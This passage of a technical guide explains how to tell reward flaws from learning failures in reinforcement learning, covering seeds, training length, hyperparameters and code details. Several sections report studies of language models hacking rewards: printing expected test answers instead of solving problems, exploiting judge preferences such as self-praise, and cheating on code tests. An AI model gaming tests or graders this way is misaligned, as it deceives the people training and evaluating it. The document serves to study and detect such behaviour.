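The formula is less useful when most runs succeed and some fail completely, because the designer then wants to know how often runs fail. If 30% of seeds fail, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.7³, or 34%. The last column below gives the highest failure rate that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

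| Number of runs | Chance of missing a failure that affects 30% of seeds | Highest plausible failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 30 | Less than 0.01% | 10% |

Three good runs can therefore come from a learner that fails more often than it succeeds. Ten runs will nearly always include a failure if 30% of seeds fail, but they have a 35% chance of including none if 10% of seeds fail.

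### Published rankings that few runs could not support

Agarwal and colleagues examined how much such uncertainty had affected published results. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice per game, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. The researchers ran each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those runs to see what someone with fewer runs would have concluded.

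The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that published values were often far from the expected value. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues also compared an algorithm with itself, using separate sets of runs. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians could differ by 20%. When they artificially raised one set's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to establish the improvement, and when they raised them by 10%, they needed 100.

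How researchers scored a run could matter more than the algorithm. CURL, one of the five, looked better than DER because its published scores were the highest reached in evaluation during training, while DER's were from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER came out far ahead. A designer can make the same mistake by comparing the best score from one run with the final score from another.

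Because 50 to 100 runs usually take too much compute, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting confidence intervals and the full distribution of scores. It also recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean works well for ranking algorithms over many games, but on a single task it can hide the failures a designer is looking for. If two of ten runs fail completely, for example, it leaves out both.

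### Whether practice and variance have improved

By 2026, many papers reported confidence intervals, often for the interquartile mean, but Tanaka and Mahmood argue that these don't measure how much individual runs vary. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, and it narrows as they add runs. Someone about to train one robot needs to know the spread between runs, which adding runs doesn't reduce. Some studies also still use small samples; *GzDRL* used five runs per group.

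Tanaka and Mahmood trained agents with PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. About 68% of the resulting sets of scores departed significantly from a bell curve. Some were lopsided and others had two separate peaks. On a task where the agent must swing up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed, scoring around 0.

An average hides this kind of result. Suppose seven of ten runs earn 900 and three earn 0 on a task with a maximum of 1,000. The average is 630, which no run earned. A band of one standard error around it runs from 493 to 767 and contains none of the runs. A band of one standard deviation runs from 195 to 1,065, so it leaves out all three failures and includes impossible scores.

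Newer algorithms vary less from run to run, but the improvement is uneven. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, a 2022 algorithm that learns a model of its environment. TD-MPC2, its 2024 successor, had a gap of 18%. On five Atari games, Rainbow scored far higher than the older DQN, but the gap fell only from 17% to 14%. All of these gaps are larger than the 5% for supervised learning. Each algorithm had its own settings, and the control algorithms had different training budgets, so these figures reflect common setups more than the algorithms themselves.

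### Ten seeds with a penalty for cheating and ten without

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of every seed in an experiment on reward hacking. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained to write short Python programs. The prompt showed the model one test, and the rest were hidden. A program earned 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. The model could therefore earn almost the full reward by writing a program that only printed the expected answer.

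In half of the runs, the reward also included a penalty of λ × ψ, with the weight λ set to 10. Here ψ is the estimated probability that the model cheated, which a probe calculates from the model's internal activity after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. At λ = 10, a program with ψ = 0.5 loses 5 points, while it can gain at most 1.

The table shows the percentage of 60 new problems on which each trained model passed the visible test, followed by the percentage on which it passed all the tests.

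| Seed | λ = 0: visible / all | Outcome | λ = 10: visible / all | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 / 2 | Hacking | 55 / 38 | Honest |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | Collapsed | 42 / 23 | Honest |
| 2 | 97 / 2 | Hacking | 47 / 37 | Honest |
| 3 | 93 / 2 | Hacking | 47 / 38 | Honest |
| 4 | 98 / 2 | Hacking | 0 / 0 | Collapsed |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | Collapsed | 68 / 35 | Hacking |
| 6 | 100 / 2 | Hacking | 55 / 45 | Honest |
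| 7 | 100 / 2 | Hacking | 92 / 7 | Hacking |
| 8 | 90 / 2 | Hacking | 45 / 35 | Honest |
| 9 | 8 / 0 | Honest | 52 / 27 | Honest |

Jiang and colleagues call a run collapsed if it passes the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, and hacking if the two percentages differ by more than 30 points. They call every other run honest, regardless of quality, and the one "honest" run without a penalty didn't fully solve any problems.

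Seven of ten runs hacked the reward without the penalty, and two of ten did with it. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the penalty made no difference. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20, and 5,860 of them put seven or more in the group without the penalty. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 11,720, so p is about 0.07. With ten seeds per group, the drop from 70% to 20% is therefore just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The same rates with 20 seeds per group, 14 hacking runs against 4, would give a p of about 0.004.

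The result also depends on one borderline run. The run with seed 5 and the penalty counts as hacking because its two percentages differ by 20 problems out of 60, over the limit of 18. If it had counted as honest, p would have been about 0.02.

The share of problems fully solved in each run is more informative than the run's label. It averaged 1% without the penalty and 28.5% with it, and the nine best runs all had the penalty. If the penalty made no difference, the chance that the nine best runs would all fall in the same group would be about 1 in 8,400. The evidence that the penalty helped the model solve problems is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the number of hacking runs.

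The runs without a penalty show both a reward flaw and a learning failure. Printing the expected answer earns at least as much reward as writing a correct program, and slightly more if the correct program is longer. This flaw is present under every seed, including the three whose runs didn't exploit it. Those three runs earned far less than the hacking runs, so they also have a learning failure.

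Seed 7 with the penalty is harder to diagnose. The probe may have missed its shortcuts, in which case this run found a flaw that the other runs didn't. Or the probe may have detected them, and the run kept incurring a penalty that code without shortcuts would have avoided. The pass rates can't distinguish these cases, so the designer would have to compare the full reward, including the penalty, that seeds 6 and 7 earned on the same problems.

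### What the pattern across seeds can show

When some seeds fail and others succeed, the well-behaved runs can serve as reference policies for the rest. If they have a clearly higher return, the other runs failed to learn, while a higher return for the badly behaved runs points to a reward flaw that training exploited in only some runs.

Failure in every seed doesn't prove that the reward is flawed, because exploration can fail every time, as it did in all ten runs on the grid with a pit worth 5. Tanaka and Mahmood's results suggest that this happens in larger problems too. On 26 of 48 control tasks, even the 95th percentile PPO run averaged less than 200 of a possible 1,000 points over training. The same was true of TD-MPC on only 17. So on at least nine tasks, nearly all the PPO runs did badly even though TD-MPC earned more under the same reward, with a twentieth of the training steps.

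Success with every seed doesn't prove that the reward is sound either. The reward may have a flaw that is too hard for this learner to find within the training budget, as with the boat that drives the course.

### A procedure for repeating a run

1. Before training, decide what counts as failure, how many runs to do and when to measure them. Otherwise it is tempting to stop when the results look right or to move the line around a borderline run.
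2. Run the original seed a second time if the software is meant to be repeatable. If the bad behaviour returns exactly, the designer can add logging and find out when it began.
3. Train with new seeds and leave everything else unchanged. If the aim is to prove a learning failure, the designer can stop at the first run that earns clearly more, after testing both policies again on fresh episodes. To estimate how often training fails, ten runs are a reasonable minimum. To compare two versions of a reward, use the ten runs to estimate σ and put it into the formula above.
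4. Keep every run, including those that crashed or collapsed, and explain any that are missing. Jiang and colleagues lacked test results for some early seeds in their main experiment because they had added the periodic tests later. They said so, and checked that those seeds had cheated about as often during training as the rest.
5. Plot every learning curve as its own line, once for return and once for the task metric. Tanaka and Mahmood draw all the runs faintly and highlight those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which remains readable with 100 runs. With ten, the individual lines are enough. They reveal whether a middling average comes from ten middling runs or from seven good ones and three failures.
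6. Plot the final return of each run against its task metric, with one dot per run. Dots that rise together suggest that the bad runs have a learning failure. Dots that fall as return increases suggest a reward flaw, and the run with the highest return is the first one to watch on video.
7. If the aim is only to get one working policy, choose the best run by the task metric and test it again on new episodes. Don't report its score as typical of the reward. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average lie 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the reward.

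## Training for longer or shorter

Runs with different seeds usually stop at the same step, so all of them can stop too early. The agent may not yet have learned the behaviour that earns the most, which can make a sound reward look flawed. It may also not yet be good enough to exploit a flawed reward, so the flaw can go unnoticed. To check for either problem, the designer changes the length of training and keeps the reward and the learner the same.

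### An agent too weak to cheat

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) faced both possibilities in one experiment. Camera Dropbox is a game on a 4×4 grid watched by a camera. The agent is supposed to score once, but it can score twice by putting a box in front of the camera. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to prevent such tricks. The agent learns to maximize reward over only the next few steps, and the reward is the approval of an overseer that considers later consequences.

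The original experiments used about a million steps of PPO. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA with a perfect overseer ended with 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath took these figures from data released with the original work and did not repeat the long runs.

Heath's own runs replaced the perfect overseer with imperfect ones, including classifiers trained on recorded behaviour. The runs lasted 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps. An episode can take up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps are about 30 full-length episodes, compared with 20,000 episodes in the original. The best run with a learned overseer lasted 1,536 steps and showed no hacking, but the agent did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time.

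The 11.9% could be mistaken for evidence that the learned reward is bad, and the 0% for evidence that it prevents cheating. Heath cautions that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". This agent rarely managed to score once, and blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes more correct moves. Heath also raises the possibility that the learned overseer's approval is too noisy to train any coherent policy, in which case a longer run would fail too. Most of the settings had only one seed.

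Two controls at 1,536 steps, one agent trained on the ordinary reward and one trained with the perfect overseer, would make the result easier to interpret. If the agent trained on the ordinary reward doesn't block the camera either, we can't infer anything about the learned overseer from the absence of hacking. The low success rate is no evidence against the learned overseer if the agent with the perfect one also succeeds about 12% of the time.

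### More capable agents and sudden shifts

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of how reward hacking changes as agents improve. It uses four environments: a road network where the agent drives some of the cars, an epidemic where it sets social-distancing rules, a diabetic patient to whom it gives insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards and scored the trained agents with a separate "true" reward, which served as the task metric.

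Pan and colleagues made agents more capable in four ways: larger neural networks, more training steps, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. Most of the experiments varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine written rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases, the fall was sudden and came with a different kind of behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

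In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows all 21 cars to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the car on the ramp stays there and the others drive at 30, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or 28.6. Stopping earns more reward, but the car on the ramp never arrives. Someone who tested only small networks would have seen every car merge and had no reason to suspect the reward.

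Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps only in Riverraid. The true reward in that game was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the written reward penalized jerky flying too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell. Their summary lists a Riverraid reward of this kind among the four written rewards that caused no fall in the true reward, apparently because the summary relies mainly on results from varying network size. If so, longer training exposed a flaw that enlarging the network did not.

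More optimization sometimes helped. Another Riverraid reward function rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored higher, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still.

Pan and colleagues also found that written and true rewards usually agreed across the episodes of a single policy, even where training on the written reward lowered the true one. The agreement was stronger for policies from the first 1% of training than for fully trained ones. A designer who compares the two rewards only on an early policy will therefore tend to be too optimistic.

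### Four planted preferences

These experiments show that capability matters, but say little about how many steps it takes for a flaw to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this directly. In rubric-based training, one language model writes answers and another, the judge, scores them against a list of criteria. Judges have preferences of their own, for example for long or flattering answers. Wang and colleagues planted known preferences by adding a bonus to the score:

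J = J₀ + α × b.

J₀ is the ordinary score, which they used to measure quality. A second judge sets b to 1 if it finds the planted feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between J and J₀, and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds. The table gives the most common onset step, with the full range in brackets.

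| Planted preference | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Blessings and warm closing phrases | Not exploited | 68 (68–79) |
| A fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | Not exploited |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |

A designer who stopped at step 60 would have seen no hacking in any of the eight settings, and one who stopped at step 400 would have missed the self-praise on both sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the two unexploited features were too rare in those kinds of answer and that much longer training might have led the model to exploit them.

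They did find a pattern in the six onsets. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and the model exploited it last. The planted words and warm closings were about equally common in both kinds of answer, and the model exploited them early. A feature that often accompanies good answers may spread because training reinforces the whole answer. This explanation is tentative because there were only six cases.

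Hacking also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the planted words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with α at 0.3, step 91 at 0.5 and step 70 at 1.0. A designer who reduces the weight of a suspicious term and trains for the usual number of steps may only have postponed the hacking.

### Why nothing seems to happen for so long

A behaviour can spread steadily and still seem to appear suddenly. Suppose the untrained policy cheats in 0.1% of attempts, and each update multiplies the odds of cheating (the chance that it cheats divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 1.05. If p₀ is the starting rate, cheating reaches half of all attempts after

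ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / ln 1.05 = 142 updates.

The cheating rate takes 81 updates to reach 5% and another 121 to reach 95%. At 5%, someone reading 20 attempts still has a 36% chance of seeing no cheating. If cheating had started ten times rarer, the rate would have reached both levels only 47 updates later. Useful behaviour can grow in the same way, which is one reason a long plateau can end in rapid improvement. Real runs are less regular, and a behaviour that the agent never tries cannot grow.

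*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which language models learned to write code and could cheat on the tests. It defined onset as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half its attempts. With the same starting model, onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. More attempts could make onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to discover early on how to cheat. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach onset sooner.

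Repeated runs with identical settings varied too. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset of cheating in five others, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11.3%. They used the simulator to order problems in ways that delayed onset by 96.6% on average. The delay helps if the aim is to get a good model before cheating takes over, but the loophole was still there, so a designer who judged the reward by these runs could have trusted it for nearly twice as long.

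### Reading the two curves

No fixed number of steps is safe, so the designer needs to plot the written reward and the task metric against training steps, measuring both on the same test episodes. The reward should be on its original scale, because some programs, including Heath's, rescale rewards during training, and a rescaled curve can move when the behaviour hasn't changed. Software can flag the patterns below, but each has more than one possible cause.

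| The two curves | Most likely cause | What else could produce the pattern | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay flat and low | A learning failure | An impossible task, or a flawed reward whose best policy the agent has already found | A reference policy in the same environment, then training from easier starting positions |
| Both rise | Unfinished training under a reward that has worked so far | A flaw the agent can't exploit yet | The same run for twice as long |
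| The reward rises and the metric falls | A reward flaw | Different test problems for the two measures, or a learner that has missed a better policy | An earlier and a later policy on the same new episodes, then a longer run |
| Both collapse | A learning failure | A fault in the environment or the evaluation code | Training from the last good policy with a smaller learning rate |

When the reward and the task metric both stay flat, the height of the reward curve matters. In the grid with two pits, the task metric stays at zero whether a pit is worth 5 or 20, because the trained agents never reach the goal. The designer can tell the learning failure (at 5) from the reward flaw (at 20) only by comparing the agents' return with the best available return.

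More training is often a poor response to a flat learning curve. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row and the agent picks randomly between two options each time, doubling the run from 10,000 to 20,000 episodes raises the chance of a first success from about 1% to 2%. Starting some episodes one or two choices from the end quickly shows whether the agent can learn from the reward.

The limits of the task are also worth checking. Verma trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool, and it kept failing on questions that needed several searches. The program was cutting it off after too few turns. When Verma raised the limit to four turns and resumed training, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points. He attributes the gain to the new limit, which is plausible, but the model also received more training.

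A flawed reward is easiest to trust when the training reward and the true metric are both rising. It is also too early then to choose between two rewards, because one that starts slowly may overtake the other. A metric that levels off after rising deserves attention too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that can exploit the test of their own answers, some models started cheating after their true reward had plateaued. Two Qwen models almost never cheated at first, but learned to within 100 steps and reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%.

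*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives an example of reward rising while performance on a stricter test fell. The share of solutions that passed the flawed test used for training climbed to 0.86. The share that passed the stricter test, which training didn't use, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Open cheating increased mainly in the last 60 steps. Before that, more and more solutions passed the flawed test but only partly met the stricter one. A search for known cheats would therefore have revealed the problem later than the stricter test did.

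Reward and accuracy have to be measured on the same problems. In another of Verma's search experiments, the training score reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, while accuracy on new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% between steps 500 and 1,000. Verma diagnosed reward hacking, because the reward gave points for good search habits even when the answer was wrong. But the score came from training questions, so memorization could explain part of the gap between score and accuracy. Computing the full reward on the new questions would show whether it does.

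Even a rise and fall in scores on the same problems doesn't prove that the policy with the highest reward is bad. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus. If the better model could add a sentence praising itself without the ordinary judge marking it down, it would earn the bonus on top of its higher score, and the other model's lower score would be at least partly a learning failure.

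Sometimes reward and accuracy both collapse as training continues. If the fall in reward is real, it proves a learning failure, because the learner had already found a policy that earned clearly more under the same reward. The reward may be flawed as well. Verma's search run collapsed around step 1,302, with answers so long that the program cut them off. He doubled the length limit, and the model collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the structure of the reward was to blame. The second collapse suggests that the length limit wasn't the cause, but it doesn't rule out an unstable learner. If a smaller learning rate prevented the collapse and accuracy still fell as the reward rose, the run would have had both a learning failure and a flawed reward.

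When a policy gets worse with further training, a checkpoint saved before the decline may still be useful if it does well on the task metric in new episodes. The decline starts at different steps in different runs, so stopping every run at the step where one of them peaked is unreliable. Early stopping also doesn't fix a flawed reward.

### Doubling the run

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) shows how to test whether a run was long enough. Models trained on easier coding problems cheated less, but they might have been slower to learn to cheat. The researchers extended every run on the easy problems from 400 to 800 steps. Neither cheating nor performance changed significantly, so unfinished training probably doesn't explain the lower rate of cheating.

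Extending a run can only reveal problems that appear during the added steps. In Wang and colleagues' runs, extending training from 400 to 800 steps would have revealed self-praise on both sets of tasks, but extending it from 200 to 400 would have revealed it on neither. The designer also has to check whether the learning rate decays over the planned length of the run. If it does, the first half of an 800-step run isn't the same as a 400-step run, and adding steps at a learning rate near zero tests very little.

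If doubling the training length is impractical, the designer can first train the agent on examples of the suspected exploit, then run reinforcement learning with the written reward to see whether the exploit becomes more common or disappears. This avoids a long wait for the agent to discover the exploit. *Countdown-Code* includes such an experiment with models that had not cheated on their own. One of them, Llama3.1-8B, still hardly ever cheated, so a negative result applies only to the learner and the number of steps tested.

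## Changing the hyperparameters, the algorithm and the code

New seeds and longer runs don't change the learner, so they may not reveal a weakness that affects every run, like the one that led all ten agents into the pit worth 5. The next test is to change the learner while keeping the reward the same.

### Writing down the predictions first

The designer changes one part of the learner (a hyperparameter, the algorithm or the code library) and keeps the reward function, observations, environment and training budget fixed. The designer then scores all the trained policies under the written reward, using the same discount factor for all of them, and under the task metric.

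Almost any result is easy to explain once it is known, so the predictions should come before the training. If the replacement optimizes better than the original, they are:

| Explanation of the bad behaviour | Return under the written reward | Task metric |
|---|---|---|
| The old learner missed a good policy that the reward favours | Rises | Rises |
| The old learner had already found what a flawed reward favours | Stays about the same | Stays low |
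| The old learner fell short, and the reward is flawed too | Rises | Stays low or falls |

The new policy serves as a reference policy for the old one, with the same limits on what the comparison can prove. If the result stays the same, the replacement may share the original's weakness. For example, an algorithm that explores in the same random way would probably also miss the goal behind the pit.

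In an example from Henderson and colleagues, the simulated one-legged robot Hopper earns a reward bonus for every step it survives. Agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from a store of past steps, did no more than survive until the limit of 1,000 steps, which earns a return of about 1,000. TRPO averaged 2,965 under the same reward, and the bonus can account for only about 1,000 of that. The reward therefore favours moving forward, and the DDPG agents that only survived had a learning failure, though someone watching the robot might blame the survival bonus.

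A fair comparison also requires tuning both algorithms equally. If the designer tries twenty settings of the new algorithm and only one of the old, the best of the twenty may score well partly by luck. Retraining it with new seeds removes that advantage.

### Network size, reward scale and three versions of one algorithm

Henderson and colleagues also measured the effect of such changes by varying one setting at a time and training each learner five times for 2 million steps. With PPO on Hopper, changing the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units lowered the average return from 2,790 to 61. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered it from 2,201 to −1,180.

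A larger network can represent more policies, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of the failure. Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much, and they suggest it may need a different learning rate or clipping setting. Enlarging only the value network, which estimates future reward, barely changed the Hopper result. Someone who had chosen the large policy network for a new task would have seen a robot that couldn't hop, with nothing to indicate that the reward was fine.

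They then multiplied every reward by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01. Earlier papers had often used 0.1, while 1 or 10 often worked well in these experiments. No constant was best in every case, and normalizing the signals inside the network changed the effect of scaling the rewards. A designer who measured progress in kilometres instead of metres could therefore stop an agent from learning without changing which policy is best.

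The code mattered as well. The table gives average returns for policy networks with two layers of 64 units.

| Algorithm and code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

The original TRPO code and the Baselines version performed about equally well on Hopper but very differently on HalfCheetah, so matching a published score on one task is weak evidence that the code is sound. The comparison also includes differences in the algorithm, since the rllab version of TRPO estimated future reward with a linear function while the others used a neural network, and some versions used different optimizers.

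### How much of PPO's advantage is in the code

Reinforcement learning libraries contain many small implementation choices that papers barely mention. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine of them in the standard PPO code, including reward and observation rescaling, a particular weight initialization, and a learning rate that shrinks during training. The standard TRPO code lacked these additions, so earlier comparisons of PPO with TRPO had changed both the algorithm and the implementation details.

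The researchers separated them by training each algorithm with and without the additions. They tuned each version and trained at least 80 agents for every number in this table.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

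On Hopper, standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 470 points. Switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO added 99 points, and the code-level changes added the other 371. On Walker2d, plain PPO did slightly worse than plain TRPO, so the code-level changes account for all of standard PPO's advantage.

How much of the improvement is credited to the algorithm and how much to the code additions depends on the order of the changes. On Humanoid, moving from TRPO to PPO gains 88 points without the additions and loses 224 points with them. Engstrom and colleagues also searched over which additions to give TRPO, while PPO got the standard package, so TRPO's lead with the additions may partly reflect the extra search. A designer who tests one change learns its effect only in that setup, and the effect may reverse in another.

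PPO's best-known feature is clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in a round of updates. Engstrom and colleagues turned clipping off and tuned the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting performance as indistinguishable from full PPO's. That is fair for Humanoid and roughly fair for Hopper, but on Walker2d the version without clipping scored 2,867 and full PPO scored 3,292, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

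*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) extended this work with more than 250,000 experiments on five control tasks, and found that the initial distribution of actions had a surprisingly large effect on performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that PPO's implementation is part of the algorithm. So "we used PPO" doesn't identify the learner well enough for a diagnosis, and upgrading a library between two runs changes the learner.

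Finding the responsible detail can take many training runs. Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of only four additions, which took 16 versions with five seeds each, on top of a search for the learning rate. Testing all nine this way would have taken 512 versions. A faster approach is to start with the library that works and swap in half of the other library's choices, then keep halving whichever group causes the drop in performance. If only one of nine differences is responsible, this takes at most four comparisons, but it can fail if two choices cause a drop only when combined.

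### Settings that belong partly to the reward

Some settings in the learner's configuration change the agent's objective, so a designer who treats them as ordinary hyperparameters can change it without noticing.

**Scaling and clipping.** The standard PPO code divides each reward by a running measure of how much returns vary, and also clips rewards, usually to a range of −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the best policy for the reward, but clipping can. Suppose one route offers a single reward of 100 and another offers three rewards of 20, and ignore discounting. Under the written reward, the first route is better by 100 to 60. If the code clips each reward at 10, the learner receives 10 for the first route and 30 for the second. It will learn to take the second because of the clipping, which doesn't appear in the reward function.

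Scaling the rewards can also matter when the learner adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, as PPO often does to encourage exploration. If the weight of that bonus is fixed, dividing the rewards by 10 shifts the balance between reward and bonus as much as making the bonus ten times larger.

**The discount factor.** On the grid with two pits, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.85 made the pit worth 5 a better destination than the goal. Software that tunes hyperparameters may still adjust the discount factor along with the learning rate. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts both, by default keeping the discount factor between 0.95 and 0.999. A reward 100 steps away keeps 0.6% of its value at a discount factor of 0.95 and 90% at 0.999.

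The designer can avoid confusion by using two discount factors. One expresses how much later rewards matter for the task and stays fixed whenever policies are scored. The other is used in training, and the designer may tune it like any other setting. If a policy trained with a lower discount factor earns less under the fixed one than another policy does, that is a learning failure, and the training discount factor may be the cause.

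**Time limits.** Most training programs cut an episode off after a set number of steps, even when the agent might have continued. The code often treats this cut-off like a real ending, such as a fall. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the next state. After a real ending there is no next state, so the estimate includes only the reward. After a cut-off, leaving out the next state's value makes the current state look worse than it is.

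Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and every episode stops after three steps. The agent starts in random places and can't see how much time is left. A square next to a goal gets the right value, 49 or 19. On any other square, a third of the agent's moves run into the time limit, so the learned value is

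v = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × v′ = −1 + 0.66v′,

where v′ is the value of the next square on the way to the goal.

For example, a square might be two moves from the goal worth 20 and five moves from the goal worth 50. The values below come from that formula and from the discounted returns without a time limit.

| Destination | Learned value with the cut-off | Actual return without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
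| The goal worth 20, two moves away | 11.5 | 17.8 |
| The goal worth 50, five moves away | 6.9 | 43.1 |

The agent goes to the nearer goal, although the other would earn more than twice as much, because the code mishandles the end of the episode. A designer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the reward for the nearer goal is too high. Raising the reward for the other goal would only hide the bug.

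If the time limit is not part of the task, the code should keep the estimated value of the next state when the limit cuts an episode off. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more often.

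If the deadline is real, the agent needs to observe the time remaining. Hopper agents given this information learned to throw themselves forward just before the end to gain distance. This is the right behavior if the task ends at the deadline, but not if the robot has to keep going, so the designer has to decide which task is intended before calling the behavior a reward flaw.

### A system that runs the comparisons itself

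FARL automates much of the design loop. A language model writes reward functions, chooses what the agent observes, and selects the learner and its settings. When a design fails, the system diagnoses it as follows:

1. The language model examines the learning curves, optimizer statistics and recorded episodes. It checks whether higher reward goes with better task performance, and at which milestone progress stops.
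2. It proposes an explanation and states which part to change, what effect to expect, and what result would count against the explanation.
3. A control program fixes the two designs, the seeds and the number of training steps. To test a specific explanation, it keeps the other compatible parts unchanged.
4. After training, the program checks that the intended code and settings actually ran. If they didn't, the explanation remains untested.
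5. The prediction counts as supported if the changed design does better on average and in more than half of the paired seeds. Opposite results contradict it, and mixed results leave it open.
6. The system stores the result with the conditions of the test, so a reward that failed with one learner remains available for another.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 are easy to copy by hand. The rule in step 5 is lenient because, with three seeds, a change that does nothing will look better on at least two of them half the time. Also requiring a better average removes only some of those false positives.

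Jin and colleagues compared PPO with A2C, an older relative, on DoorKey, a 5×5 grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach the exit within 250 steps. They trained each learner for 300,000 steps with five seeds, keeping the reward, observations and exploration procedure the same. PPO completed the task with one seed and never with the other four, for a completion rate of 20%, while A2C completed it with all five. If the two learners were equally good, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 5%. Five further A2C runs with new seeds and a million steps also reached 100%, so A2C's result was not due to luck.

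Besides the algorithm, the PPO and A2C runs differed in the learning rate, the discount factor, the bonus for random actions and a setting used to estimate the value of actions. The bonus for random actions was 93 times larger in the PPO runs, which makes it an obvious possible cause of the difference in results. Running PPO with A2C's four settings, and A2C with PPO's, would show whether the algorithm mattered at all.

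The PPO result may not be a learning failure, because Jin and colleagues report completion rates for this comparison and not returns. By their description, the agent is rewarded mostly for changes in what it can see, including 0.8 for a step forward that brings the exit into view. No term rewards reaching the exit. Leaving only avoids the remaining step penalties, which are 0.0015 each and so at most 0.375 in an episode. If an agent could step back and forth to bring the exit into view again, it would get more reward by staying. The four unsuccessful PPO agents may have been stuck, or they may have got higher returns than the A2C agents did. Scoring all ten policies under the written reward would show which.

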